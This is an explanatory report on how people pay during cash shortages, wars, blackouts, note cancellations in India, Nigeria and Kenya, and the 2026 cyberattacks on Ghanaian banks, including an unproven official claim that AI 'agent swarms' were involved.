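Most of the replacement notes were dollars that travellers brought back from border towns in Colombia and Brazil or that relatives sent from abroad. The central bank introduced higher-value bolívar notes only in June, according to Citizen Digital's *Venezuela adds bigger bank notes due to hyperinflation* (2019), three months after the first blackout.

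During Venezuela's blackouts, people with relatives abroad or savings in dollars could eat, while many others had money in the bank that they could neither spend nor withdraw. A student quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Blackouts aggravate political crisis in Venezuela* said that his family's lunch had cost $20, more than three times the monthly minimum wage. This makes it hard to believe that the poor could get dollars without too much trouble, as Bloomberg's *Once-Forbidden U.S. Dollar Is Suddenly Everywhere in Venezuela* says both rich and poor could.

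Venezuelans used dollars before the blackout and continued after the power returned. Caracas Chronicles' *How Dollars Make It Into Venezuela* (2019) dates open payments in dollar notes to 2015, and the government began relaxing its currency controls in August 2018. Some shops that set prices in dollars during the blackout kept doing so afterwards. Later in 2019, one bank executive told Bloomberg that dollars accounted for about 30% of transactions. Robins's *Alternative remittances to Venezuela* cites an estimate of 61% of retail transactions in 2021, though the share has since fallen.

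## How do people pay when banks or networks stay down through a war?

After the hurricane in Puerto Rico, everyone wanted the banks to work again, and a plane carrying notes left for the island within a week. In a war, the people who control the banks, the phone masts or the border may be unable or unwilling to restore payments, as has happened in Myanmar, Tigray, Sudan and Gaza since 2020. Gaza's case is recorded in unusual detail because aid agencies tracked what people paid to turn a bank balance into notes. In 2025 some paid more than half of the money they withdrew, but by late 2026 people were paying to get rid of notes.

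### What a banknote costs

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, bank staff walked out in protest and most branches shut. The central bank limited withdrawals, so people bought banknotes from brokers with money from their accounts, paying more than the notes' face value. The extra amount is called the cash premium.

Brokers usually quote a fee, which they take out of the sum transferred. At a 25% fee, a customer who transfers 100 receives 75 in notes. Each unit of cash has then cost 100 ÷ 75, or 1.33 in deposits, so a 25% fee is a premium of 33%. In general:

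deposit money per unit of cash = 1 ÷ (1 − fee)

The difference between the fee and the premium grows quickly as the fee rises. At a fee of 50%, cash costs twice its face value, a premium of 100%. The premiums reported for New York in 1907 and for Greece were 7% or less.

Shops can also reveal the premium by charging more for digital payments. If flour costs 100 in notes and 135 by phone, the premium is 35%, equivalent to a broker's fee of 26%.

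### Why Gaza ran short of usable notes

Gazans use the Israeli shekel, so no local authority can print more. Israel stopped letting cash in when the war began in October 2023, to make it harder for Hamas to buy weapons and pay fighters, according to Fortune (2025). Around the same time, many wealthy families withdrew their savings and fled. Foreign suppliers, worried about Gaza's banks, began to demand cash.

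The Israeli ban was one of several obstacles. The head of the Palestine Monetary Authority (PMA), which regulates the banks, said it had sent in no fresh cash partly because it feared another theft, according to the Oman Observer (2025). The PMA asked Israel in 2025 to consider letting money in, but got no reply. Even with permission, distribution would have been hard. *Gaza's cash liquidity crisis*, by the Norwegian Refugee Council, lists shortages of armoured vehicles and fuel, continued fighting and the breakdown of law and order among the reasons banks could not move notes inside Gaza.

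By July 2024 only four cash machines were working in Gaza, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *4 ATMs, 2 million people*. When the machines ran out of shekels, they sometimes dispensed Jordanian dinars, which shops refused, so people had to exchange them for shekels at a loss. The banks had received some notes that May, when the Israeli army let merchants import food, presumably because the merchants had to deposit cash before they could pay their suppliers in the West Bank by transfer.

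The notes were also wearing out, and no one was replacing them. Arab News' *Palestinians in Gaza pay high price to get hold of scarce cash* (2025) reports that merchants became reluctant to accept frayed notes, partly because their suppliers wanted pristine ones. So the supply of usable money shrank even when no notes left the territory.

### Who sold the notes

Some people got cash through a fake purchase. The customer paid 100 shekels by debit card at a shop that still had a working terminal, and the shopkeeper handed over 80 in notes. Most people went to currency exchanges instead, and some exchanges advertised on Facebook when they had shekels.

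The National's *How 2,800 shekels become 1,350* (2025) reports that businessmen who had earned large amounts of cash before the war now controlled the supply. Hassan Ali, an exchanger, told the Arabic media outlet Daraj that the cash passes through several stages and that others besides exchangers profit. He had a reason to spread the blame, but an exchanger without a large stock of notes would have had to buy them from someone.

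Gazan traders could charge far more for banknotes than the Irish supermarkets that had cashed cheques at face value, because no new notes were coming in and few people had many to sell.

The Hamas-affiliated authorities tried to cap the fee at 5% during the ceasefire of January to March 2025. Cash then became extremely scarce because brokers refused to sell at that price, according to the journalists Rahimi and Abdulfattah. At a 30% fee, within the 20–40% range they report, a broker could sell 100 shekels in notes for 143 in deposits. The cap reduced that to 105, so anyone who expected it to fail had good reason to wait before selling.

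People who depended on money paid into an account bore the fee. Kamel Abu Hazaa, a displaced man in Gaza City, told The National that he was left with about 1,350 shekels after cashing his monthly salary of 2,800. A widow interviewed by Daraj received her late husband's salary through an exchanger's account. She waited two or three days each month to collect it and lost up to 30% of it.

Many others had no wages to convert at all, since unemployment in Gaza averaged 78% in 2025.

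### How the fee rose and fell

The table combines the press reports with figures from the famine-monitoring network FEWS NET (2025), the UN World Food Programme's *Market Monitor* (2026), and the Palestinian network Raya's interview with the financial expert Ahmed Abu Qamar, *العملة في غزة تتحول إلى سلعة والدفع الإلكتروني يفرض نفسه* (2026).

| Date | Fee | Cost of one shekel in notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
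| Start of the war | About 5% | 1.05 | Fortune |
| July 2024 | 20% | 1.25 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| August 2025 | Up to 55% | Up to 2.22 | The National |
| September 2025 | 35–40% | 1.54–1.67 | FEWS NET |
| November 2025 | 19% | 1.23 | FEWS NET |
| February 2026 | 14–15% | 1.16–1.18 | WFP |
| October 2026 | 3–10%, paid by the person with notes | 0.90–0.97 | Raya |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the August figure is the highest rate a newspaper found, while the next three rows come from agencies that follow the market regularly. But rates did fall after the summer of 2025. The extra that shops charged for digital payments also fell, to around 35% in September after "unprecedented highs" in earlier months, according to WFP (2025).

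UNICEF's *Gaza Humanitarian Cash Transfer Monthly Bulletin* (2025) attributes the lower fees partly to digital payments, whose use had expanded considerably since July. People who could spend a balance directly no longer had to buy banknotes.

Falling prices must have helped too. WFP's estimate of the cost of a basic basket of household needs fell about 83%, from 11,984 shekels in July 2025 to 1,989 in December. Demand for notes would have fallen by less than that, since few families could have afforded the July basket, but each note bought more. Digital payments spread while prices were falling, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which did more to reduce the fee.

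Bank branches began to reopen in mid-October 2025, after the ceasefire of 10 October, but they had no cash. "You just come and do paperwork transactions and leave," a customer told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2025). FEWS NET reports that nine branches were operating by November, compared with 56 before the war. They were opening accounts, reactivating frozen ones and issuing phone wallets, none of which required new banknotes.

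### How phone wallets took over

A phone wallet holds a balance that its owner can send to another person or to a shop that accepts it. The PMA's instant payment system, Iburaq, had half a million users by July 2025, according to Arab News, but merchants still insisted on cash.

Registration soon became easier for merchants like the baker. UNCDF, a UN development fund, says it helped persuade the PMA to let Gazan merchants register with only an identity card. They had previously needed business registration papers and chamber of commerce certificates, which were almost impossible to get during the fighting. UNCDF's project with the payment company PalPay signed up nearly 1,000 merchants in 2025. Nearly 900 of them used printed codes that customers scan to pay, because card-reading phones cost too much for street traders.

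UNCDF calls the result "real behavioural change", but the project was small. The new merchants took about 39,000 digital payments, or roughly 39 each. Customers and merchants received about $52,000 in cashback and prizes, so some may have used the wallets mainly for the rewards. The change in the registration rule probably mattered more, since it applied to every merchant in Gaza.

Aid money gave many more customers a wallet balance to spend. Early in the war, aid agencies relied on agents who paid out cash. CALP Network (2024), a group that works on cash aid, reports that these agents kept working even when displaced, which made cash one of the few kinds of aid to reach the whole Gaza Strip continuously. As banknotes grew scarce, the agencies moved to wallets. By late 2025, wallets carried more than 60% of humanitarian cash transfers, according to OCHA (2025), the UN's humanitarian coordination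 office. The share of vendors accepting them rose from 30% in May to more than half by September.

Recipients might have preferred to spend their aid by phone because it bought more food that way. In September, a family that cashed out 100 shekels from a digital wallet could buy 60 to 65 shekels' worth of food. Digital prices were 35% higher than cash prices, so spending the 100 shekels by phone bought food worth 74 shekels at cash prices. The family still lost about a quarter of its aid, and nearly half of the vendors did not accept digital payment. By October, 75% of UNICEF's recipients were spending their aid only digitally.

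Shops that accept wallet payments also need to be able to spend the money, as Greek shops did with their card takings. If their suppliers accept wallet payments too, the shops don't have to buy banknotes to pay them. By February 2026, people in Gaza made most purchases through apps, and most shops had stopped charging extra for app payments. Withdrawing cash still cost 14–15%, presumably because some sellers accepted only cash.

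The World Food Programme (WFP) was by then moving a growing share of recipients from food parcels to monthly payments into digital wallets, according to the UN (2026). These payments still depended on donations. In July, WFP planned to pay 100,000 households a month, with reduced amounts for some, so that its money would last until late November (WFP, 2026).

### Paying to get rid of cash

Notes became less useful as digital wallets spread. In April, WFP's *Palestine Market Monitor* (2026) reported that no more than 30% of the cash was still in circulation after worn money, especially the ten-shekel denomination, had been removed. In September, *المصيدة الرقمية* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency Safa, described merchants who refused all cash and pushed customers to pay electronically.

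By October, people had to pay a fee to turn notes into a wallet balance. Abu Qamar told Raya that the fee was 3–10% for some of the newer notes, so 1,000 shekels in cash might become only 900 in a wallet. He said that people could not exchange old notes for new ones, and that the large traders who control imports had gained more say over which money everyone else accepts. A shopkeeper who takes a torn note that the importer will refuse has money but cannot spend it. Abu Qamar calls such money the "idle shekel".

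The 20-shekel note was affected most because it changes hands more often than other notes and wears out faster. Some sellers began refusing even new ones, so people needed more coins and other small change. In some cases 70 shekels in small denominations bought 100 in notes, making change worth 43% more than notes. This premium was higher than in Ireland, where gas-meter shillings had sold for 25% above face value.

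Small change, notes and wallet balances therefore had different values in Gaza, although all were counted in shekels. These differences also explain how households could complain of a cash shortage in April and shops could refuse cash in September, since people lacked cash that others would accept.

Safa, a partisan source, presents the refusal of cash as part of an Israeli plan to tighten financial control over Gaza. A simpler explanation is that merchants feared being stuck with worn notes. But the worry behind Safa's claim is reasonable, since banks can freeze accounts but not the cash people hold. Digital payment is also hard for older and vulnerable people to use because of Gaza's poor technical infrastructure, according to Abu Qamar.

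The reversal has lasted into December. Euronews' *من البحث عن "الكاش" إلى دفع عمولات للتخلص منه* (2 December 2026) reports that Gazans have gone from searching for cash to paying commissions to get rid of it.

### When the phone network goes too

War can also take down the networks that phone wallets need. The PMA set up a service that sends payments as short codes over the mobile network, so people can pay without a smartphone or the internet, though they still need a mobile signal.

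War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Many bank branches in Khartoum closed or were looted, and people came to depend on Bankak, the phone app of a single bank, the Bank of Khartoum. The app also became part of an informal transfer network. A Sudanese worker in the Gulf could pay a dealer there, whose partner in Sudan credited the worker's family through the app. The partners settled up later, so no money had to cross the border for each payment.

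In early February 2024, Sudan's main mobile networks went down. Service soon returned to parts of the army-held east, but much of Khartoum and Darfur remained cut off for months. People who used the banking app Bankak could not reach their money. Volunteers in Khartoum had to close many of the communal kitchens they ran on donations sent through the app.

Satellite internet restored some payments. Traders brought in Starlink terminals, which work without local masts, and charged people for time online. Customers could log in for a few minutes and transfer money to a shopkeeper, or to a broker who gave them cash for a fee. The connection charge makes small payments expensive for their size. A charge of 2,000 Sudanese pounds would add 20% to a payment of 10,000 but only 2% to one of 100,000. People with little money therefore do better to send a trusted shopkeeper one large payment and draw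 on it over several days. Shop credit saves the same charges, but requires the shopkeeper to trust the customer.

The war also divided Sudan's cash. In late 2024 the central bank, which sided with the army, replaced the 500- and 1,000-pound notes in army-held areas. People had to deposit the old notes in bank accounts, which was hard for those who lived far from a working branch. The RSF rejected the new notes, so travellers and traders crossing the front line could no longer assume their cash would be accepted on the other side.

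A government can also cut off payments without a war. In July 2024, Bangladesh shut down mobile data and then broadband during student protests. Households could not top up their prepaid electricity meters by phone, so they queued at utility offices instead. Ordinary calls still worked, so a payment service using short codes could in principle have continued. Such a service would not have worked in the parts of Sudan with no signal.

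Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, had no working banks or dependable network for most of the period from June 2021 to late 2022. The federal army had withdrawn from most of the region, and people could not reach their savings or receive salaries through the banks. Aid agencies had to fly in banknotes, with the federal government's permission, to pay their own staff and running costs. A phone wallet would not have helped, because it also needs a network and an institution willing to honour the balance. Branches of the state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia began to reopen in December 2022, after a peace agreement in November.

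## How fast do people switch, and what breaks first?

Nobody records cash payments, so it is hard to measure how quickly people turn to cash in an emergency. Central banks record how many notes commercial banks collect and return each day. The difference, called net issuance, rises when the public takes more notes than it gives back. The switch from cash to digital payments is easier to follow, because digital payments leave records. This happened in India in 2016 and Nigeria in 2023, when governments cancelled most of the notes in use before printing enough replacements.

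### Reaching for banknotes

Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, estimated how much extra cash people obtained in four crises. They fitted a statistical model to daily figures from before each crisis and used it to forecast how much cash people would have obtained without the crisis. For regional crises, the forecast also used data from places the crisis had not reached. The pandemic reached every euro country, so they used data from the same days in earlier years instead.

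In the 90 days from 24 January 2020, when authorities confirmed Europe's first COVID-19 cases, net issuance of euro notes averaged about 616 million euros a day, against a forecast of 320 million. The study puts the increase at 94%. It also gives the daily effect as 260 million euros, which doesn't match the other figures, but the increase was large by any of them. The increase started slowly, and about 10 billion of the 19.5 billion euros in extra notes went out in the month after the first lockdowns on 9 March.

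Net issuance can rise even when people withdraw less. For much of 2020, banks collected fewer notes than usual from the central banks but returned even fewer, because people were using less cash in shops and keeping more of it at home.

The reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was faster. In Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Finland, net issuance of cash averaged 38 million euros a day over the next month, 36% above the forecast of 28 million. It peaked at 80 million in one day at the end of February. The extra demand had faded by about the third week, after totalling about 211 million euros, or roughly 12 euros per resident. Payment systems there were still working, so people were presumably preparing for a failure, although refugees also needed euros.

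During the Iberian blackout, people reacted within hours. On Spain's islands and in Ceuta and Melilla, where the power stayed on, cash machine withdrawals surged the same day, according to the ECB study. Some of these customers may have been about to travel to the mainland. Mainlanders had to wait for their machines to restart, and their withdrawals over the following days were about 41% above the model's estimate for a simple return to normal, which suggests they were adding to their cash reserves. Even before the blackout, 39% of Spaniards kept some cash at home as a precaution, according to a 2024 survey.

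Using the Netherlands, Austria and Finland as the comparison, the study estimates that Greeks obtained an extra 11.2 billion euros in notes in the six months from mid-December 2014. The demand came in bursts. On 18 June 2015, when euro area finance ministers met without reaching a deal, net issuance exceeded 300 million euros. Greek bank deposits fell by several times the 11.2 billion in the first half of 2015, so a large part of the withdrawn money probably went abroad.

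These are good estimates of how fast people obtain notes, but people may have kept the notes without spending them. Nobody has comparable figures for how fast people start spending them.

### India cancels its notes overnight

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86% of the currency by value. People could deposit the old notes and still spend their bank balances by card or cheque, but new notes were scarce because the central bank had printed few in advance, to avoid revealing the plan. At first, cash machines paid out no more than 2,000 rupees (about $30) per card per day.

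Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Cash and the Economy*, took advantage of the fact that new notes reached some districts much sooner than others. Using records from about 4,000 cash depots, they calculated for each district:

Z = (new notes + small notes still valid) ÷ all notes before the announcement

In December 2016 the median district had 42% as much currency as before. The district at the 10th percentile had 22%, and the one at the 90th had 70%. The researchers then compared changes in jobs and in night-time light measured by satellite across districts. Night-time light is a rough guide to economic activity, including that of informal businesses.

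The comparison is fair only if the central bank did not favour districts that were already doing better. It probably could not have done so, because few officials knew of the plan and the bank did not know where the old notes were. Before November, jobs and night lights had also followed similar trends in the better- and worse-supplied districts.

The results for employment come to roughly:

percentage change in employment = 3.4 × ln(Z)

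where ln is the natural logarithm. For the median district, ln(0.42) is about −0.87, so employment was about 3% lower than it would have been. Night lights dimmed by about 10% in such a district. Other research suggests that output changes by about three-tenths as much as night lights, which again gives a fall of about 3%.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the shortage reduced national economic activity by at least 3% in November and December, which cut growth for the quarter by at least two percentage points. They call this a minimum because a district short of cash also buys less from its neighbours, and a comparison between districts misses the losses they share. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

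India's official GDP figures barely reflected the cash shortage. Between surveys, statisticians estimate informal output mainly from the performance of larger, formal firms, which depended less on cash. The informal sector employs about 81% of workers, so the official figures could easily have missed much of the damage.

Still, a 3% fall in output is small for a country that had lost more than half its usable cash. Between October and December, cash machine withdrawals halved, while card payments in shops grew sixfold and phone wallet payments doubled. The researchers suggest that shops also gave credit or kept accepting the old notes, but they had no data on either.

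### Who switched in the first week?

Phone wallets spread fastest among shops. On the largest wallet platform, the number of transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023, *Shocks and Technology Adoption*). A shopkeeper needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. Card payments rose because existing cardholders used their cards more often, and there was no clear surge in new cards.

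Supermarket shoppers also switched mostly to debit cards. The share of spending in cash fell from 72% in October to about 52% in November, according to *Digital Payments Induce Excessive Spending*, an early version of *Digital Payments and Consumption* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The November figure includes a week before the announcement, so the switch was probably larger by the end of the month.

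The later version finds that the digital share of shoppers' payments rose by an extra 3.4 percentage points for every ten points more they had relied on cash. Heavy cash users therefore switched more than others, but closed only about a third of the gap in digital use. They also spent more, which the paper attributes to digital payments being less noticeable. Crouzet and colleagues find that households in districts more exposed to the shortage cut total consumption, mainly of non-essentials such as recreation. Supermarket shoppers were probably better placed than most Indians to pay without cash.

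Shops that had started using wallets kept them after the notes returned. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower if shops had gained nothing from others joining. When more shops accept wallets, customers have more reason to get one, which makes wallets more useful to other shops.

### Nigeria's digital payments break down

Nigerians had more warning but a harder time switching. In October 2022, the central bank announced new 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes and originally set 31 January 2023 as the last day for the old ones. Currency in circulation fell 70%, from about 3.3 trillion naira at the end of October to 982 billion in February (Monye, *Why Nigeria's Controversial Naira Redesign Policy Hasn't Met Its Objectives*, 2024). By late February, the authorities had withdrawn about 1.9 trillion naira in old notes and printed only 300 billion in new ones (LSE,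 *Going digital could help avert another cash crisis in Nigeria*, 2023).

People tried to pay by bank transfer, but many transfers failed and banking apps malfunctioned, as TechCabal's *Killing cash in Nigeria* (2023) describes. Refunds could take days or weeks, according to *Redesign gone wrong?* by the Nigerian rating agency Agusto & Co. A failed transfer could therefore leave a customer with neither the goods nor the money to try again. Some customers moved to newer digital banks such as Opay, Palmpay and Kuda.

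Growth in electronic payments accelerated only modestly while most of the country's cash was disappearing, although one would have expected a much bigger rise. BusinessDay reports that the value of instant payments in January was 46% higher than a year earlier, compared with 39% growth in December. TechCabal's *Did the naira scarcity improve adoption of digital payments in Nigeria?* reports that electronic transactions fell for two consecutive months in early 2023. Transactions usually fall after the December holidays, so this decline is compatible with faster year-on-year growth.

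*Nigeria notes redesign and a cash crunch*, published by CashEssentials, a site that promotes cash, reports that agents raised their commissions on withdrawals, a black market in new notes developed, and Uber drivers cancelled trips when passengers could not pay in cash. Petty traders reportedly began refusing the old notes early because they feared missing the deadline.

Nigeria's authorities eventually ended the shortage largely by bringing back the old notes and letting people keep using them. By April, currency in circulation had recovered to 2.4 trillion naira.

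Nigeria's economic growth slowed from 3.52% in the last quarter of 2022 to 2.31% in the first quarter of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigeria Gross Domestic Product Q1 2023*, which attributes the slowdown to the cash shortage. Growth in trade, which includes shops and markets, fell from 4.54% to 1.31%, the newspaper Leadership reports. In a survey by the research firm SBM, 37% of businesses had laid off staff or cut their hours (Ukpe, 2023, *36.96% of Nigerian businesses forced to lay off staff*). Opitz-Stapleton, Alasia and colleagues also found hardship among rural herders and farmers who had relied on cash to trade livestock and buy fodder, medicines and food (*Impacts of Naira Redesign on Livelihoods in Hayin Ade and Wuro Bappate*).

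Monye also cites a business advocate's estimate that Nigeria lost 20 trillion naira, about $40 billion. That would be close to a tenth of a year's output, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown of about one percentage point in one quarter. But Nigeria's official figures may well understate the damage, as India's did, because the informal economy makes up 65% of GDP and about 90% of its transactions are in cash. Nobody has published an estimate for Nigeria as careful as the Indian one.

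### What stops, and when?

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones. It lists when each problem became visible. No single country had all of the problems.

| When | What stops or runs short | What replaces it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Cash machines (Spain, 2025) | Notes people already have | People without notes |
| Hours | Small shops and restaurants (Spain) | Large shops with generators | Small shops, and restaurants most of all |
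| Hours | Card payments for fuel (Spain) | No evidence | No evidence |
| Hours | Bus, train and taxi fares | No evidence | No evidence |
| Days | Supplier credit, where people doubt the banks (Cyprus, 2013) | Cash on delivery, or part payment in cash | Shops without enough notes to restock |
| Days to weeks | Coins (Cyprus; Ireland, 1966) | Coins bought above face value (Ireland) | People who need exact change |
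| Weeks | Notes for wages (Ireland) | Shop takings exchanged for cheques | Employers, in staff time |
| Weeks | Cash sales of livestock (Ireland; Nigeria, 2023) | No evidence | Farmers and herders |
| Weeks to months | Imports (Greece, 2015) | Stocks and accounts abroad | Firms that rely on local banks |
| Months | Public wages in ordinary money (Argentina, 2001) | Provincial notes | Staff and shops, when the notes trade at a discount |
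| Months | Willingness to hold more cheques (Ireland, 1970) | Overdrafts, once the banks reopen | Firms with bad cheques |
| Months | Usable notes (Gaza, from 2023) | Phone wallets | People who must turn a balance into cash |
| Months | Investment (Ireland; Greece) | Nothing, as firms postpone it | No reliable estimate |

In the first hours, people and shops have to rely on what they already have. A family can spend the cash it keeps at home and a supermarket can start its generator, but they can't get more cash or another generator that afternoon. The table lists no replacement for card payments at petrol stations because no one counted how many drivers paid in cash. Transport is a bigger gap in the evidence. Some passengers must have had trouble paying fares during the blackouts, but none of the payment studies measured this.

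After a few days, who runs short depends on how often they need notes. Employers who pay weekly wages in cash run short sooner than those who pay monthly by transfer. Imports and investment usually fall later, because firms have inventories and can put off buying a machine more easily than a household can put off buying food.

Supplier credit can fail early or late. It lasted for months in Ireland, where suppliers did not doubt the banks, but failed within days in Cyprus, where they did. A plan that assumes shops can restock on credit for the first week would therefore have failed in Cyprus.

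### What sets the speed?

The clearest evidence is for familiarity. Crouzet and colleagues compared Indian districts in the same state but at different distances from nine cities where many shops already used the wallet. Districts closer to these cities adopted it faster, even after the shortage ended. Distance did not predict the spread of mobile phones or online loans in the same way, so wallets probably spread faster nearby because more people already used them, rather than because of other advantages of being near a big city. Card payments also rose without a surge in new cards, which is further evidence that familiarity matters.

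A familiar payment method can still fail if it depends on cash and cash runs short. Kenya gave people four months to exchange its old 1,000-shilling notes in 2019, and nearly 80% of adults used the mobile money service M-Pesa. Yet *Demonetisation, Crime Perception and Welfare* (Wang, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of mobile money fell in rural areas. Rural customers depend on local agents to turn their mobile balances into cash, and the agents were short of notes. Rural households that used only cash suffered income losses more than twice as large as those of neighbours with mobile money.

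Wang and colleagues compared surveys in Kenya with surveys in Ghana, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, which had not cancelled any notes. Some of the surveys date from 2021, so differences in how the pandemic affected these countries may have distorted the results. The explanation about the agents is still convincing, because an agent with no notes cannot pay anyone.

Indian districts that received fewer new notes saw larger increases in wallet and card payments, and larger falls in employment. Because this evidence comes from a shortage of cash, it does not show how much an extra 100 euros at home would help a family through a blackout. To find out, researchers would have to compare what households with and without cash reserves managed to buy, and no one has done so for Spain.

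The effect of advance warning is much harder to assess. Indians had less than four hours, Nigerians about three months and Kenyans four, yet Nigeria still had a severe shortage. Its digital systems and supply of new notes were also worse prepared, so warning time alone cannot explain the difference. People also need a way to use the time. The Irish collected cheque books and the Greeks collected banknotes, while Nigerians queued for new notes that the banks did not have. The early refusals by petty traders suggest that a deadline can make a shortage start sooner. The effect of warning is also hard to separate from the effect of notes already held, since people use a warning to withdraw notes.

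Knowing a customer clearly helps a seller decide whether to give credit, as Irish publicans did with their regulars, but nobody has measured how much this speeds up the switch. The Irish evidence is mostly interviews and newspaper reports, and shops that knew their customers well often had other advantages, such as plenty of cash coming in.

Confidence in bank balances probably matters most when a seller has to wait for the money. Cyprus alone isn't enough evidence for this, because fear and delay affected shops there in the same way. Greece is the closest to a case of fear without delay. Depositors were afraid, but domestic transfers still worked, and card use rose sharply.

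## What have cyberattacks on banks done to everyday payments?

A cyberattack can stop payments even when the banks are solvent, the power is on and there is plenty of cash. In most known cases, the attack has cut off some ways of paying for several days and left others working. After attackers struck Ghana's banks in late November 2026, the Russian technology site CNews reported that the country's electronic banking, including card payments, had stopped completely. Reports from Ghana describe a smaller but still serious failure.

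### What stopped in Ghana

On Friday 27 November, customers of several Ghanaian banks could not use their banking apps or short-code services. *Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks* (2026), a report in the local newspaper The New Statesman, lists the banks as Access, GCB, First Atlantic, Fidelity and Stanbic. The digital platform of GCB, the country's biggest lender, was still down on Sunday, according to Vanguard's *Banks in Ghana hit by cyberattacks* (2026).

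At first the banks gave customers explanations other than cyberattacks. GCB, Access, Stanbic and a sixth bank, NIB, blamed system maintenance, while Fidelity reported technical difficulties, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026). On Sunday the central bank, the Bank of Ghana, confirmed the attacks in a press release, *Recent Cyber Attacks and Service Disruptions*.

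The worst disruption was to instant transfers between banks and to transfers between bank accounts and mobile money wallets. The wallets themselves kept working, with lower daily limits. The table shows what each channel normally carries, using October figures from The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026). A dollar was worth about 12 cedis (GH¢).

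| Channel | Transactions in October | Value (GH¢bn) | Average (GH¢) | On 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile money | 1,090 million | 552.1 | About 510 | Working, with lower limits |
| Between bank accounts and wallets | 36.4 million | 7.4 | About 200 | Disrupted |
| Instant transfers between banks | 18.4 million | 107.7 | About 5,870 | Disrupted |

Mobile money normally handles about 20 times as many transactions as the other two channels combined, so electronic payment had clearly not stopped. Fidelity and First Atlantic said their cards, cash machines and agents still worked, and GCB told its customers to use cash machines. But nobody has published figures for card payments or cash withdrawals during the attack, so it is hard to say how well these services worked.

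Radio France Internationale reported (allAfrica, 2026) that people were turning to cash because they could not access their mobile money. The broken link between banks and wallets helps explain how this could happen while the wallets were still working. Suppose a worker in Accra has 3,000 cedis of wages in her bank account and usually moves 500 to her wallet for food and fares. With the link down, her wallet soon runs out. She could withdraw 500 in notes and have a mobile money agent credit her wallet, but it would be simpler to spend the notes directly.

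Many Ghanaians were already used to paying in cash. The New Statesman cites a survey in which 55% of digital payment users still paid in cash about half the time.

### Part of the outage was deliberate

On Monday 30 November, GhIPSS, the company that runs Ghana's interbank payments, suspended some services to contain the threat from cyberattacks. Banks had to meet new security requirements before they could restore online banking. On Thursday 3 December, the communications minister told parliament that eight commercial banks had not yet restored it but that he expected them to do so by the end of the day, according to The New Statesman's *Eight commercial banks still lack online services after cyberattacks* (2026). By Sunday the central bank considered the attacks largely contained, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026).

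Some customers therefore went without online banking for at least six days. The number of banks the attackers reached is less clear. Greig (2026) writes of dozens in *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions*, but reports name only six. Customers would not be able to tell whether their bank had lost its transfers because attackers had entered it or because GhIPSS had switched them off.

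The central bank also cut the daily limits on bank accounts and wallets, and limited mobile money agents for the first time. Customers who needed to pay more had to visit a branch and prove who they were. Banks stayed open longer, and some branches were due to open on a public holiday and a Saturday. The central bank pointed customers to cash machines, short codes, agents and GhanaPay, a wallet service offered by the banks, according to a Ghanaian Times report carried by allAfrica (2026).

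The limits make sense as a way to slow theft. The central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, had warned that stolen funds could pass through a bank account or wallet into crypto-assets within a weekend. But lower limits slow employers' payments just as much, and these arrived at the end of the month, when wages and suppliers' bills were due. *Ghana Digital Banking Disruptions Threaten To Raise Business Costs* (Boadu, 2026) describes firms, traders and workers having to use cash machines, agents and branches instead. The limits on agents must also have made it harder to move money between bank accounts and wallets as cash.

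No one has published an estimate of what the disruption cost. Several reports mention losses of GH¢209.7 million from cyber incidents in 2026, but that figure covers January to September, before these attacks.

### Was AI involved?

The claim that AI carried out the attack comes from the central bank. Asiama told a bankers' dinner that "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI programs divide up the work, had intensified that week. Graphic Online's *'Agent swarm'* uses general research and incidents elsewhere to explain how such attacks work, but contains no evidence from the Ghanaian banks.

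Officials have also disagreed about how much they know. The communications minister told parliament on 1 December that the government knew who was responsible and how they had done it, but he named nobody. Two days later Elhanan Owureku Asare, the central bank's head of fintech, said that the banks were fighting an enemy "that we don't know" (Serwaa, 2026, *BoG says containing AI-powered cyberattacks remains the immediate priority*). Asare added that some firms had reported more than 200,000 attempts to get into their systems in a day. Ordinary automated tools can produce that many attempts without AI.

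Police had arrested six people by 3 December, and a government task force had a week to deliver its first report. Asiama may well be right that AI played a part, since he can see evidence that the public cannot, but so far nobody has shown this publicly.

The central bank said there was no indication that anyone had compromised deposits. Asare explained that the institution, not the customer, would bear any loss, and asked people who found money missing to report it. The assurance that deposits are safe can hold in this sense even if someone has stolen from an account, as long as the bank refunds the money. Greig asked the authorities whether attackers had taken any money and got no answer.

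### Bank Sepah, June 2025

On 17 June 2025, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had wiped the data from the systems of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank that pays many members of the armed forces. The press reported that branches had closed and that customers could not reach their accounts or use their cards. The Iranian news agency Fars warned of trouble at petrol stations, which relied on the bank to process payments.

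It is hard to tell how much of the hardship the attack caused, because many people were leaving Tehran and wanted cash and petrol at the same time, and the government cut off most internet access soon afterwards. Iranians with an account at another bank could presumably use it, and others had whatever cash they were carrying, but nobody measured how many people relied on either. Fars expected a repair within hours, but reports of problems continued for days.

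Bank Sepah later resumed service, so it must have kept or recovered usable copies of most of its records. The attackers may still have been telling the truth, since they could have wiped the live systems and missed the backups. No independent investigator has published an account of what they destroyed, and no one has reported a role for AI.

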